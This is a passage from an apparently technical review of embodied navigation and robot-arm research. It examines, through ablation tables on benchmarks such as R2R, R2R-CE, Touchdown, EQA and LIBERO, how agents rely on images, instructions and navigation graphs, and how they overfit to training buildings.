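Removing both images takes away the agent's means of avoiding obstacles as well as its view of the landmarks, so the 0% without vision does not necessarily contradict the R2R result or show that agents cannot follow directions without seeing. An agent could correctly connect "left" with turning left and still get stuck against a table. The agent without vision travelled only 4.7 metres on average in unseen buildings, compared with 7.7 metres for the full agent.

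The other rows suggest that obstacles were the main problem. An agent with colour images but no depth images could in principle recognise a couch, yet it succeeded in only 4% of unseen episodes. An agent with depth but no colour succeeded in 17%. This fits Krantz and colleagues' view that agents need depth to learn to avoid collisions, so the drop to 0% can't be attributed only to a failure to ground words.

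The agent without colour images offers a better comparison, since it can still avoid obstacles. It scored 3 points below the full agent in unseen buildings and 1 point below in seen ones. Krantz and colleagues note that its score of 17% in unseen buildings equals that of the agent without directions, and take this as a hint that colour matters for grounding. The evidence is weak, because the full agent gained only 3 points from having directions and so was doing little grounding even with colour. Depth images also show the shapes of stairs, doorways and furniture, so removing colour does not remove every landmark.

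### Continuous agents back on the graph

Krantz and colleagues also made the reverse comparison. They scored the paths of their best R2R-CE agent, which succeeded in 32% of unseen validation episodes, as if it had been moving on the R2R graph.

To convert a path, they began at the starting viewpoint and went through the agent's recorded positions in order. For each position, they chose the nearest viewpoint to it from among the current viewpoint and its neighbours. They then submitted the resulting paths to the R2R test.

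The converted agent succeeded in 24% of test episodes, compared with 43% for RCM, a graph-trained agent with a similar attention design. Krantz and colleagues focus on a measure that also accounts for efficiency. It multiplies each success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, so an agent gets full credit only if it takes no detours. On this measure the converted agent scored 0.21, RCM 0.38, and the best graph-trained agent in the comparison 0.47.

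The conversion put the continuous agent at a disadvantage. The agent could not normally succeed on the roughly 20% of R2R routes that are impassable in the 3D reconstructions. Its converted path could also zigzag between viewpoints where it had walked through a space with few of them. Krantz and colleagues estimate that these effects lowered the score by about 0.10, based on the drop from 0.30 to 0.20 in the unseen validation buildings. Adding 0.10 to the test score gives 0.31, which is still below RCM's 0.38.

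The remaining gap is consistent with a benefit from training and moving on the graph. But it can't be attributed to the graph alone, because agents on the graph usually see a full panorama, while this one saw only a 90-degree view.

### Restoring the open moves

If the graph supplies several kinds of help, some may matter more than others. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments*, tested this in R2R-CE by restoring the help piece by piece. They gave every agent a panorama, so the field of view was the same throughout. Success rates in unseen buildings were:

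| How the agent moved | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Small steps and turns | 27.3 |
| Turns, then jumps along the graph | 28.3 |
| Choice of any direction, then a small step | 32.0 |
| Choice among the open directions, then a small step | 37.7 |
| Choice among the open directions, then a jump to the next viewpoint | 39.3 |

Letting the agent jump from one viewpoint to the next added only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Letting it choose a direction directly, instead of turning towards it step by step, added 4.7 points. Telling it which directions were open added another 5.7. Hong and colleagues conclude that knowing where it is possible to go is the bottleneck in learning to navigate.

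They suggest that a list of open directions turns navigation into a matching problem. The agent no longer has to tell floor from obstacle in its images and only has to decide which option best fits the text. Their agents used images to help make this match. A non-visual agent on the R2R graph has the same list but matches the text against the bearings alone.

A robot can also use its sensors to estimate the list of places it can go next. In *Sim-2-Sim Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Krantz and Lee (2022) moved an agent trained on the R2R graph into R2R-CE. They added one component that used the panorama and a laser scan of nearby obstacles to propose up to five places to go, and another that walked the agent to the place it chose. The combined system succeeded in 44% of test episodes, compared with 32% for the best previously published system.

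The agent still had trouble on routes with stairs, possibly because the estimated list gave each proposed place a distance and a heading but no elevation. Without elevation, the agent could not find the stairs by slope, as it could on the real graph.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, repeated the comparison with recent general-purpose models that had received no additional training for the task. In the basic version, a model could request the view from a single forward-facing camera and move with the usual small steps and turns. In the waypoint version, a trained component used depth measurements to propose up to five stopping points. The model received four views with these points marked on them, along with the direction and distance of each point in text, and chose where to go. Both versions used the same 100 R2R-CE episodes:

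| Model | Small steps and turns (%) | Proposed stopping points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 81 |

The smallest model's success rate rose from 5% to 43% with no change to the model itself, so the 5% is a poor measure of how well it understood the directions. The 0% scored by the R2R-CE agent without vision may be a poor measure too, since that agent might also have done better with a list of places it could walk to.

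The strongest models gained almost nothing, presumably because they could already tell from the camera image which ways were open and how to get there. They still had some trouble moving, because the basic version reports every step as completed even if an obstacle has blocked it. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 18 episodes. Another copy of the model reviewed the logs and images and found that in 10 of them the agent had not noticed blocked steps. In one case, the agent stood at the same doorway for more than 100 steps.

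All of these models saw images in both versions, so the comparison measures how much they benefit from help with movement, not how well they would navigate without images. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the waypoint version provides four views and the basic version only one, so some of the gain may come from seeing more of the room. To measure how far the stopping points can replace sight, researchers would have to keep the text list of directions and distances and hide the images.

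### Counting exits on Manhattan streets

The experiments in R2R-CE changed both how agents moved and what information they received. Schumann and Riezler separated these two factors more cleanly in their study of street navigation by keeping the graph and the available actions the same and removing only the number of exits at the agent's current position.

The navigation graph connects 29,641 street panoramas in Manhattan. The agent can go forward, turn to the next street on its left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops at the goal or at an adjacent panorama. Routes are typically 35 to 45 panoramas long. Most panoramas lie partway along a street and have two exits, ahead and behind, while those at intersections have three or more. An agent that receives the number of exits at each panorama can follow "turn right at the second intersection" by counting the panoramas with more than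 two.

Schumann and Riezler used two sets of directions. For Touchdown, people wrote directions while moving through the panoramas, and often mentioned visual details such as the colour of a store. For map2seq, they wrote directions from a map that showed landmarks such as shops and parks. These are the success rates in the part of Manhattan that the agents had not seen in training, in per cent:

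| Agent | Touchdown | map2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Images and number of exits | 14.9 | 30.3 |
| Images only | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Number of exits only | 9.5 | 30.5 |
| Neither | 2.8 | 5.5 |

Success fell by more than two thirds on both datasets when the agents were not given the number of exits. On map2seq, removing the images made no difference as long as the agents still had that number. Images alone raised success by only about 1.5 points over having neither input, so the agents could not reliably recognise an intersection on an unfamiliar street by sight.

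Removing the number of exits hurt the agents less in familiar streets. Success fell from 29.1% to 25.5% on Touchdown and stayed about the same on map2seq, at 46.7% with the number and 47.5% without. The agents had apparently learned what the intersections in the training area looked like, and this knowledge did not carry over to the rest of the city.

Images did raise success on Touchdown in the unseen area, from 9.5% to 14.9%. To find out why, Schumann and Riezler split the task into three parts: facing the right way at the start, taking the correct turns, and stopping in the right place. They tested each part separately by supplying the correct actions for the other two.

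| Part of the task | With images (%) | Without images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the right way | 84.1 | 60.5 |
| Taking the correct turns | 52.4 | 57.9 |
| Stopping in the right place | 35.2 | 34.0 |

Nearly all the benefit of images came at the start of the route. Touchdown agents begin facing a random direction, and the text tells them how to orient themselves, for example by turning until some scaffolding is on their right. The graph contains no information about scaffolding, so the agent needs the images. In map2seq the agent already faces the right way, which explains why images made no difference there. Once under way, the agent took the correct turns slightly more often without images.

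Some of the graph information mattered only because of a quirk in the simulator. When the agent arrives at a new point, the simulator rotates it to face the nearest street. At a three-way intersection, this may already have turned the agent to the right, so if it then follows an instruction to turn right, it goes the wrong way. Schumann and Riezler therefore gave the agent its change in heading since the previous step. Without this input, success fell from 30.3% to 23.6% on map2seq but hardly changed on Touchdown.

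An agent on this graph could work out the number of exits for itself by turning left until the first view reappeared. But Schumann and Riezler acknowledge that this number would not be available in a continuous environment, where a robot would have to recognise the intersection on its own.

They also tested which words the agents relied on by hiding either the object words or the direction words in the Touchdown text during both training and testing. Hiding object words barely affected success, but hiding direction words such as "left" and "right" lowered it significantly. The agents still did fairly well without direction words, probably because they could infer some of the turns from the surrounding text. Agents that had images showed the same pattern in both familiar and new streets, and mostly ignored the words for landmarks even when the landmarks were in view.

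## What an agent can do without the instruction

An agent that has images but no directions is not told which of many possible routes to take, so it can beat chance only if the routes are predictable. Many R2R routes are predictable, and so are the questions and tasks in several related benchmarks.

### Regularities in the routes

R2R routes are all of similar length, never double back and tend to be fairly straight. Ku and colleagues measured how much this helps an untrained agent in unseen buildings. They gave the agent the correct first move, after which it went straight ahead and stopped after five moves, the average for R2R's training routes. It succeeded in 27.2% of episodes, compared with 8.2% when it set off in a random direction. (The random walk in R2R's original tests, which turned right when blocked, succeeded in 16.3%.) On Room-Across-Room's more varied routes, an agent given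 the correct first move succeeded in only 13.7% of episodes.

Individual actions are predictable too. For the R2R training routes, Thomason and colleagues plotted the probability of each action given the one before it. After each action, a few next actions account for most of the probability. Left turns rarely come straight after right turns, presumably because the demonstrations turn the short way round towards the next viewpoint and never need to turn back.

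An agent with neither text nor images can predict its next action from such a grid and the list of open moves. In an invented example, a right turn is followed by another right turn in 50% of cases, a forward move in 49% and a left turn in 1%. The uncertainty about the next action is then about 1.1 bits, compared with 2.6 bits for an even choice among the original agent's six actions. The list of open moves can reduce it further. If a wall blocks the way ahead, only the two turns remain, and the probability of another right turn rises to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.01), or 98%.

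An agent can predict most actions correctly and still fail to complete a route. On a route of three right turns, two moves forward, two left turns, three moves forward and a stop, an agent that always repeats its last action correctly predicts six of the ten actions after the first. The four it misses are all the decisions on the route: the two points where it should stop turning, the point where it should turn left and the point where it should end the episode. This helps explain why the agent with only its action history did little better than a random walk in unseen buildings.

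With images, an agent can also exploit familiar layouts. About 4,700 training routes run through 61 buildings with roughly 117 viewpoints each, so an average viewpoint lies on about four routes. An agent that recognises a viewpoint can learn which exits those routes took. This helps explain why the images-only agent trained with student forcing did more than twice as well in seen buildings as in unseen ones. In R2R-CE, where images also help the agent get around obstacles, an agent without instructions reached 17% even in unseen buildings.

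### Looking for objects without knowing which

R2R's directions describe a route. In other benchmarks the text gives only a target, and the agent has to work out the route itself. Thomason and colleagues built one such test, THOR-Nav, in simulated kitchens. The agent starts at a random place and has to approach the fridge, the garbage can or the microwave, depending on the question it receives. Its visual input includes a mask that labels the type of object at each pixel, so it does not have to learn what a fridge looks like. These are the success rates in per cent:

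| Agent | Seen kitchens | Unseen kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 77.7 | 18.1 |
| Images only | 35.6 | 7.5 |
| Question only | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Action history only | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Random actions (no training) | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The images-only agent did far better than chance, but it had only three possible targets. If it reached appliances as reliably as the full agent and chose among them at random, and if all three were equally common as targets, it would succeed a third as often as the full agent, in 25.9% of seen episodes and 6.0% of unseen ones. Its actual scores were somewhat higher, perhaps because one appliance was the target more often than the others or was easier to reach. Thomason and colleagues attribute the result to biases in the structure of the scenes.

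The question alone was almost useless, because an agent without images cannot work out where to walk from the word "microwave". R2R's text is more useful on its own because it describes the turns.

Embodied Question Answering (EQA) puts the agent in a simulated house and asks it something like "What color is the car?" The agent has to find the car and then answer. Thomason and colleagues tested the two parts separately. For the navigation part, they placed the agent 10, 30 or 50 actions from the object and measured how far away it ended up, in metres:

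| Agent | 10 actions | 30 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.97 | 4.17 | 8.83 |
| Images only | 0.95 | 4.11 | 8.83 |
| Question only | 0.99 | 4.64 | 9.51 |
| Action history only | 0.89 | 4.53 | 9.56 |

A lead of 6 centimetres at the middle distance means little, but the near-ties at all three distances suggest that the full agent gained nothing from knowing what it was looking for. A person who hears "bathtub" heads for the bathroom, but Thomason and colleagues suggest that the connection between the question and the route was too remote for the model to learn. The shortest distance hardly tests navigation, since the agent with only its action history finished closest to the target.

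### Answering without looking

In the second part of EQA, the roles of the two inputs change. Thomason and colleagues gave the answering model the last five images from the correct path, so poor navigation could not affect the result. They compared EQA with IQUAD, a dataset of questions about simulated rooms, for which the model received an accurate overhead map of every object. The share of correct answers, in per cent, was:

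| Model | EQA, unseen | IQUAD, seen | IQUAD, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 64.0 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Question only | 48.8 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Images only | 44.2 | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| Most common answer | 19.8 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

On EQA, a model given only the question scored within about 15 points of the full model. The answer to half the questions about bathtub colour is grey, so a model that has learned this gets half of them right. The images-only model did not receive the question, but it could pick out a prominent colour or the type of room, which are common answers.

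The EQA dataset excludes questions whose answers have less than half the maximum possible entropy, a filter meant to prevent such guessing. That threshold still allows very uneven answers. If half the bathtubs are grey and the rest are spread evenly over five other colours, the entropy is 2.16 bits out of a possible 2.58, or 84% of the maximum. The question easily passes, although an agent that always answers "grey" is correct half the time.

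IQUAD's designers instead generated object arrangements at random. Its questions ask whether an object is present, whether it is inside another object, or how many there are, from zero to three. With random arrangements, the same question can have different answers in the same room, so its wording gives no clue to the answer. The best possible guess is right 50% of the time for the two kinds of yes-or-no question and 25% of the time for counting, which averages 41.7%. A map without a question is no better, because it does not show which object the question is about. The full model's score of nearly 90% therefore required both inputs, though the model was given an accurate map and did not have to recognise objects itself.

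Randomising the answers left part of the task predictable. In THOR-Nav, which uses a subset of IQUAD's questions, images alone still helped an agent navigate.

EQA's weakness was already known by then. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) compared complete systems, which navigated and then answered, with "blindfold" models that received only the question. One blindfold model only looked up the question in the training set and gave its most common answer there. It could do this for 927 of the 933 test questions, because they also appeared in training.

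The lookup gave the correct answer 48.5% of the time. The best navigating system in the comparison scored 53.6% when it started 10 steps from the object, but only 44.3% when it started 50 steps away. Even a model that received images from a perfect route reached only 55.9%. The paper concludes that the systems of the time could not make good use of their surroundings, and that navigating lowered their scores.

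Another blindfold model, which averaged the vectors of the words in the question, correctly answered 53.3% of colour questions and 51.7% of location questions, but only 9.1% of questions such as what is on or next to an object. The last kind made up 2.4% of the training set and had more varied answers.

*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) accepts that the blindfold model had the best answer accuracy among the earlier methods, but objects that its navigation was no better than random. The other systems got much closer to the object, which the paper takes as support for their answers. This is good evidence for their navigation, but it does not show that they used what they saw to answer, because an agent can reach a bathtub and still answer "grey" from a pattern learned in training. To show that they used vision, they would have to answer more accurately than the blindfold model.

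### Robot arms that ignore the instruction

Researchers working on robot arms have since run into the reverse problem. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as to put a bowl on the stove, and produces the arm's movements. It learns from demonstrations, and in many datasets people have repeated one task many times in the same scene. Lian and colleagues give the example that when a cabinet appears in such data, the task is nearly always to open it. The model can then infer the instruction from the scene.

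The researchers who ran the LIBERO experiment also compared models on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated tasks. A model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and one trained with instructions in 47.8%. A third experiment shows the limits of relying on the scene. A model trained without instructions on images from varied real scenes almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different, although it had fitted its training data reasonably well. A model of the same design with instructions averaged 55.2% there.

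These results also hold for a small model. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model with 48.9 million parameters, a small fraction of the usual number. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene supports ten tasks, it succeeded in 95.8% of trials with the instruction and 9.2% without it, close to the 10% a model would score by always performing the same task. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks in which the scene makes the task clear, removing the instruction slightly raised the success rate.

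To test whether ordinary models rely on the scene, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) gave a fully trained model, OpenVLA-OFT, a blank instruction. The model's success on LIBERO-Object, where each task has its own arrangement of objects, hardly changed. The paper concludes that the model behaves more like one with no language input.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran the same test on three models. These are their success rates in per cent:

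| Model | Object, normal | Object, blank | Goal, normal | Goal, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 98.8 | 26.8 | 95.8 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 56.6 | 98.0 | 10.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT did not use the instruction on one set of tasks and depended on it completely on the other, so the description in *LIBERO-Plus* is too broad. The large drops for π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO-Object are harder to interpret, because removing an input only at test time can itself cause failures.

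Giving the agent a valid instruction for a different task avoids this problem. Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO scenes but asked for other feasible tasks in them, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

To check whether the new tasks were just harder, Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from some of the scenes and left the instructions unchanged. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. The models had evidently been moving the arm towards the familiar object, though removing it also left them with fewer objects to choose from.

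Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ruled out more alternative explanations by changing only the object named in the instruction. The required movement and destination stayed the same, and the robot could see and reach the newly named object. In LIBERO-Object, four models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, two of the models completed the task with the original object in 74.2% and 90.8% of trials, and with the requested one in 5.8% and 3.3%.

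Simple classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations could accurately identify the requested object, so the activations did encode the new word. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence also lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO-Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. A model can therefore be sensitive to language without using it to choose its target.

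### Why some models neglect images and others neglect words

Xie and Alanwar (2026) review this research in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and find that models that answer questions tend to neglect the image, while models that control robot arms tend to neglect the instruction. EQA fits this pattern within a single benchmark, since the question was the better single input for answering and the images were better for navigating.

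R2R does not fit this pattern, because its agents act, yet the images often added nothing in new buildings. The neglected input is the one that contributes least once the model has the others, as measured by the conditional mutual information defined earlier. On R2R, the directions and the graph often determine the next move without images. In LIBERO-Object, the arrangement of objects already determines the task, so the instruction adds nothing.

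Xie and Alanwar tested this idea by swapping instructions between tasks that were possible in the same scene, then recording which task the arm completed. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 97% of trials. On LIBERO-Object it did so in at most 1%, and completed the scene's original task in nearly all the others. They used separately trained versions of the model for these two tests, but a single version trained on all of LIBERO also followed the new instruction in 98% of trials on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object.

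The π0.5 model also followed 97% of swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the requested task in 28% of trials, the original task in 30% and neither in 42%. The redundant instruction still influenced the model, but the conflict between the two tasks often left it unable to do either. Jiang and colleagues found a much stronger bias towards the original object in their version of π0.5, so training seems to affect how far a model ignores an input.

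Xie and Alanwar then tried to produce the neglect themselves. They trained OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The image alone identified the task, so the model did not need the instruction. This redundancy did not make the model neglect the instructions. It followed 92% of those that conflicted with the square, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was gibberish or blank, it completed the task that matched the square in 7% to 8% of trials.

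With the coloured squares, the model kept using the words even though it would have lost nothing by ignoring them. Current theory does not explain this. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that a model loses little by ignoring an almost redundant instruction, and concludes that training settles on ignoring it because this is simpler. This identifies when a model could ignore the instruction with little loss, but does not predict whether it will.

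Xie and Alanwar argue that the model's pretrained language abilities already fitted the demonstrations, so it did not need to learn what the squares meant. In LIBERO-Object, the images are easier for the model to use, because its vision network can already represent the arrangement of objects. On this account, when either of two inputs is sufficient, the model relies on the one it can use first. The evidence is still limited, since it comes from one added cue and a fairly short period of training.

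The instruction can become necessary again when the training data include different actions for the same scene. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene and up to two of each alternative task. With no demonstrations of the four alternatives, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials on them. It succeeded in 8 with one demonstration of each and 22 with two. Some of that gain must come from training on the movements themselves, but it occurred even though the main task still had at least ten times as many demonstrations as each alternative.

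## Why images could lower success in new buildings

Hu and colleagues offered two explanations for why images did not help, and sometimes hurt, in new buildings. They suspected that the agent was overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. They also suggested that an agent trained on several inputs at once may learn the easier ones and neglect the others. Later navigation experiments strongly support overfitting. The evidence for the second explanation comes mostly from other tasks and fits the R2R results less well.

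### Learning one particular staircase

R2R's 14,025 training instructions cover only 61 buildings, so they refer to only a few staircases. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent told to "go down the staircase" may connect the word "staircase" with a specific one it saw in training, then fail on stairs that look different or are in a different setting.

The scoring rule of the Speaker-Follower design shows how such a link can do harm. The vector u_j for each move joins its visual features v_j to its directional numbers d_j, so the score is a sum of two parts:

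y_j = (A s_t) · (B_v v_j) + (A s_t) · (B_d d_j)

B_v and B_d are the columns of B that multiply the visual and the directional numbers. Suppose an agent reads "turn left at the staircase" and can go left or straight ahead. The directional part gives the left exit a score of 2 and the exit straight ahead a score of 0, so without images the agent goes left with 88% probability. In the training buildings, the staircases at such turns had dark wooden banisters, and the visual part learned to give higher scores to exits with dark wood. In a new building, the staircase on the left is white and a dark bookcase stands straight ahead. If the bookcase adds 3 to the score of the exit straight ahead, the probability of going left drops to 27%. A non-visual agent cannot make this mistake, because its v_j is always zero.

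When Anderson and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they suggested that the agent's links between words and images might be quite specific to the training buildings. They had trained the agent with dropout, which randomly blanks parts of the network, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small. Despite these standard protections against overfitting, the agent still performed much better in seen buildings than in unseen ones.

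### Ruling out the directions and the graph

Zhang, Tan and Bansal tested the idea by elimination in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Their agent, a modified Speaker-Follower trained only by imitation, succeeded in 56.1% of episodes in seen buildings and 47.5% in unseen ones.

The directions for new buildings might have been harder because they described unfamiliar objects and layouts. To check, the researchers measured how many words and phrases each set of validation directions shared with the training directions. The overlap was similar for seen and unseen buildings. The agent did better on directions with more overlap, but at the same level of overlap it still did better in seen buildings.

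They then repeated Hu and colleagues' experiment by setting the visual features to zero. The non-visual agent succeeded in 38.5% of episodes in seen buildings and 41.0% in unseen ones. If it had memorised the training buildings' graphs, it should have done better in those buildings. As in Hu and colleagues' tests, this leaves the images as the source of the gap between seen and unseen buildings.

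In the original data, nearly every viewpoint on a seen validation route also lies on some training route. A high score there could come from knowing the exact spot or from knowing the building in general. Zhang and colleagues separated these by dividing some of the training buildings in two, training on one part and testing on the other. One version divided buildings into areas side by side, and another divided them by floor. Success rates, in per cent, were:

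| Division of training buildings | Routes that meet training routes | Untrained part of the same buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 56.1 | – | 47.5 |
| Side by side | 58.9 | 52.6 | 46.7 |
| By floor | 62.5 | 47.8 | 42.4 |

The agent did best where it had trained, but it also did 5 to 6 points better in untrained parts of familiar buildings than in new buildings. It could not have memorised viewpoints in the untrained parts, so it must have benefited from something that different parts of one building share.

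Success also fell as test routes got farther from the viewpoints used in training. The researchers measured the distance along the graph from each viewpoint on a test route to the nearest training viewpoint, and took the largest of these as the route's distance. With buildings divided side by side, success fell from 56.3% on routes 5 to 13 metres away to 43.6% on those more than 21 metres away. With buildings divided by floor, it fell from 58.5% within 10 metres to 42.9% at 14 to 17 metres, then levelled off at 44.1%.

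Zhang and colleagues suggest that houses and rooms have their own styles, so the same kind of object looks different from house to house and room to room. The distances alone do not prove this, because neighbouring rooms may also have similar layouts. But if layout were responsible, the non-visual agent should also have done somewhat better in seen buildings than in new ones, and it did not.

The problem also occurs outdoors. When the researchers divided Touchdown's Manhattan streets by latitude, their agent completed 17.5% of routes in the part used for training and 5.3% in the rest. On the dataset's original splits, which do not separate areas of the city, it scored 15.0% and 14.2%.

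### Images helped an agent that overfitted

Images raised the success of Zhang and colleagues' agent by 17.6 points in seen buildings and by 6.5 points in unseen ones, so a little over a third of the benefit carried over to new buildings. The 6.5-point gain is more than four standard errors by the rough calculation used earlier for the R2R tables, so chance differences between episodes are unlikely to explain it.

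Images therefore do not always lower success on R2R. Hu and colleagues' Speaker-Follower agent lost up to 6.2 points in unseen buildings when it had images, but Zhang and colleagues' modified agent of the same family gained 6.5 points from the same kind of image features. Zhang and colleagues did not test which of their modifications caused the difference.

The seen-unseen gap reflects how much of an agent's learning fails in new buildings. Comparing the agent with a non-visual one shows whether the learning that still works there outweighs the harm done by the learning that fails. An agent can have a large gap and still do much better with images than without them.

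### Replacing appearance with categories

The usual visual features for R2R come from ResNet-152, an image classifier, which turns each view into 2,048 numbers. These numbers preserve much of the detail of colour, texture and shape that an agent can memorise. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with shorter descriptions of what each view contained and left the agent and its training unchanged:

- The ImageNet labels are the classifier's own final output, a probability for each of 1,000 categories of object.
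- The detected objects come from a separate program that finds objects in images. For each of 152 kinds of object, the agent receives the total area that these objects cover, weighted by the program's confidence.
- The segmentation features give the area of the view that belongs to each of 42 categories, based on a label for every pixel.

Success rates on R2R, in per cent, were:

| Visual input | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
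|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| ResNet features | 56.1 | 47.5 |
| ImageNet labels | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| Detected objects | 55.9 | 50.0 |
| Segmentation, predicted | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| Segmentation, from the dataset's own labels | 55.6 | 56.2 |

The ImageNet labels closed the gap between seen and new buildings, but almost entirely by lowering success in seen ones. An agent can have no gap and still perform poorly, as did an earlier agent in the same comparison that succeeded in 31% of episodes in both kinds of building. The segmentation features are more impressive because they raised success in new buildings, by 5.8 points when predicted and 8.7 points when taken from the dataset's labels.

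Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the segmentation areas from the ResNet features alone, using 51 of the 61 training buildings for training and the other 10 for tuning. The agent that received these predictions therefore had no information about a new building beyond what the ResNet features contained. It did better because the small network had learned from labelled images which parts of that information correspond to categories. The original agent had to learn this from the navigation examples, and instead it fitted the training buildings in some other way.

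Segmentation also helped two existing agents in new buildings. The Self-Monitoring agent's success rate rose from 38.0% to 40.6%, and that of the Regretful agent, which can undo its moves, rose from 42.7% to 47.3%. Their success rates in seen buildings fell by 8.9 and 8.6 points, as would be expected if segmentation removed details that the agents had memorised. On the dialogue benchmark described earlier, segmentation raised the agent's progress towards the goal in unseen buildings from 3.05 to 4.41 metres. On Room-for-Room, another benchmark in the same buildings, success in unseen buildings rose only from 30.7% to 34.3%. The gap between seen and unseen buildings shrank from 23.9 to 3.7 points, mostly because success in seen buildings fell steeply.

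Hu and colleagues had tried object labels a year earlier. They kept the 150 most confident detections at each location and represented each object by its name, its attributes (such as "white") and its position in the view. The agent applied attention to these objects much as it did to image features. They tested the labels alone and together with the ResNet features, with these success rates in per cent:

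| Visual input | Speaker-Follower, seen | Speaker-Follower, unseen | Self-Monitoring, seen | Self-Monitoring, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 35.2 | 36.1 | 39.7 |
| ResNet features | 53.3 | 29.0 | 62.8 | 40.5 |
| Object labels | 38.5 | 33.5 | 48.8 | 41.6 |
| Both | 47.8 | 39.8 | 59.2 | 39.5 |

Replacing image features with object labels raised the Speaker-Follower agent's success in unseen buildings from 29.0% to 33.5%, slightly below the non-visual agent's 35.2%. The labels therefore avoided most of the harm from image features but had no measurable benefit over using no visual input. Using labels and image features together raised success to 39.8%, 4.6 points above the non-visual agent.

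That last result is hard to explain if image features only mislead. They lowered this agent's success when used alone, but raised it by 6.3 points when added to object labels. Perhaps the labels gave the agent a dependable way to connect words with objects, so that it relied less on memorised appearance, but the experiment does not test this. Object labels made little difference to Self-Monitoring, which image features had not harmed. All four of its versions scored within about 2 points of each other in unseen buildings.

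*Vision-and-Language Navigation Today and Tomorrow* (2024), a survey, lists two other methods that helped in new buildings. One drops some of the visual information about a building during training. The other trains the agent to form similar representations of images that have the same meaning but come from different buildings. *CLEAR* (2022) used the second method and reduced the gap between seen and unseen buildings from 1.6 points to 1.0 on a measure of how closely the agent follows the described path.

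*EnvEdit* (2022) instead altered the look of the training buildings and trained agents on both the original and altered versions. One kind of alteration raised success by 15.0% in one unseen building and by 7.2% in another. A different kind, which changed the appearance of objects, helped most in a third building. These gains are fairly direct evidence that agents had fitted the appearance of their training buildings, since varying it was enough to improve the agents.

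### More buildings or more directions

If agents memorise how the 61 training buildings look, training in more buildings should help more than adding directions for the same ones. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this with scans of 800 more buildings and machine-written directions.

Success in unseen R2R buildings rose from 74.8% with 200 extra buildings to 75.2% with 400 and 76.3% with 800, with the number of extra directions fixed at 700,000. Roughly quadrupling the directions to 2.9 million, with the number of buildings fixed at 800, added only 0.3 points. These differences are small, and the standard error for such a comparison is about 1.2 points. But *Learning from Unlabeled 3D Environments for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) found a similar pattern on a benchmark whose instructions name a target object. Spreading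 51,018 instructions over 900 buildings instead of 200 raised success, adjusted for detours, from 37.7% to 39.5%.

The last stage of training offers a more telling comparison. When Wang, Li and colleagues kept the new buildings in this stage, success reached 80.0% in seen buildings and 79.1% in unseen ones. When they also added more machine-written directions for the original 61 buildings, success rose slightly to 80.7% in seen buildings but fell to 77.1% in unseen ones. They attribute the fall to overfitting to the original buildings. The fall is hard to explain if agents simply lacked enough examples to learn from images.

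These experiments show that an agent can use images without a seen-unseen gap as large as those common in 2019. They did not include non-visual agents, so they do not show how much of the final 79.1% depends on images.

### When easier inputs crowd out harder ones

Adding inputs can also lower a network's accuracy in tasks other than navigation. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in video clips. A network given only the images chose the right action for 72.6% of clips. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and measurements of motion lowered it to 70.0%.

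The combined networks usually had higher accuracy in training and lower accuracy on new clips, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Wang, Tran and Feiszli give two reasons. A network with more inputs has more parameters with which to memorise examples. And inputs overfit at different rates, so a training schedule that suits one of them may be too long or too short for another. They measured the rate between two points in training as

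overfitting-to-generalisation ratio = |ΔO / ΔG|

where O is the loss on new examples minus the loss on training examples, ΔO is the change in O, and ΔG is the amount by which the loss on new examples falls.

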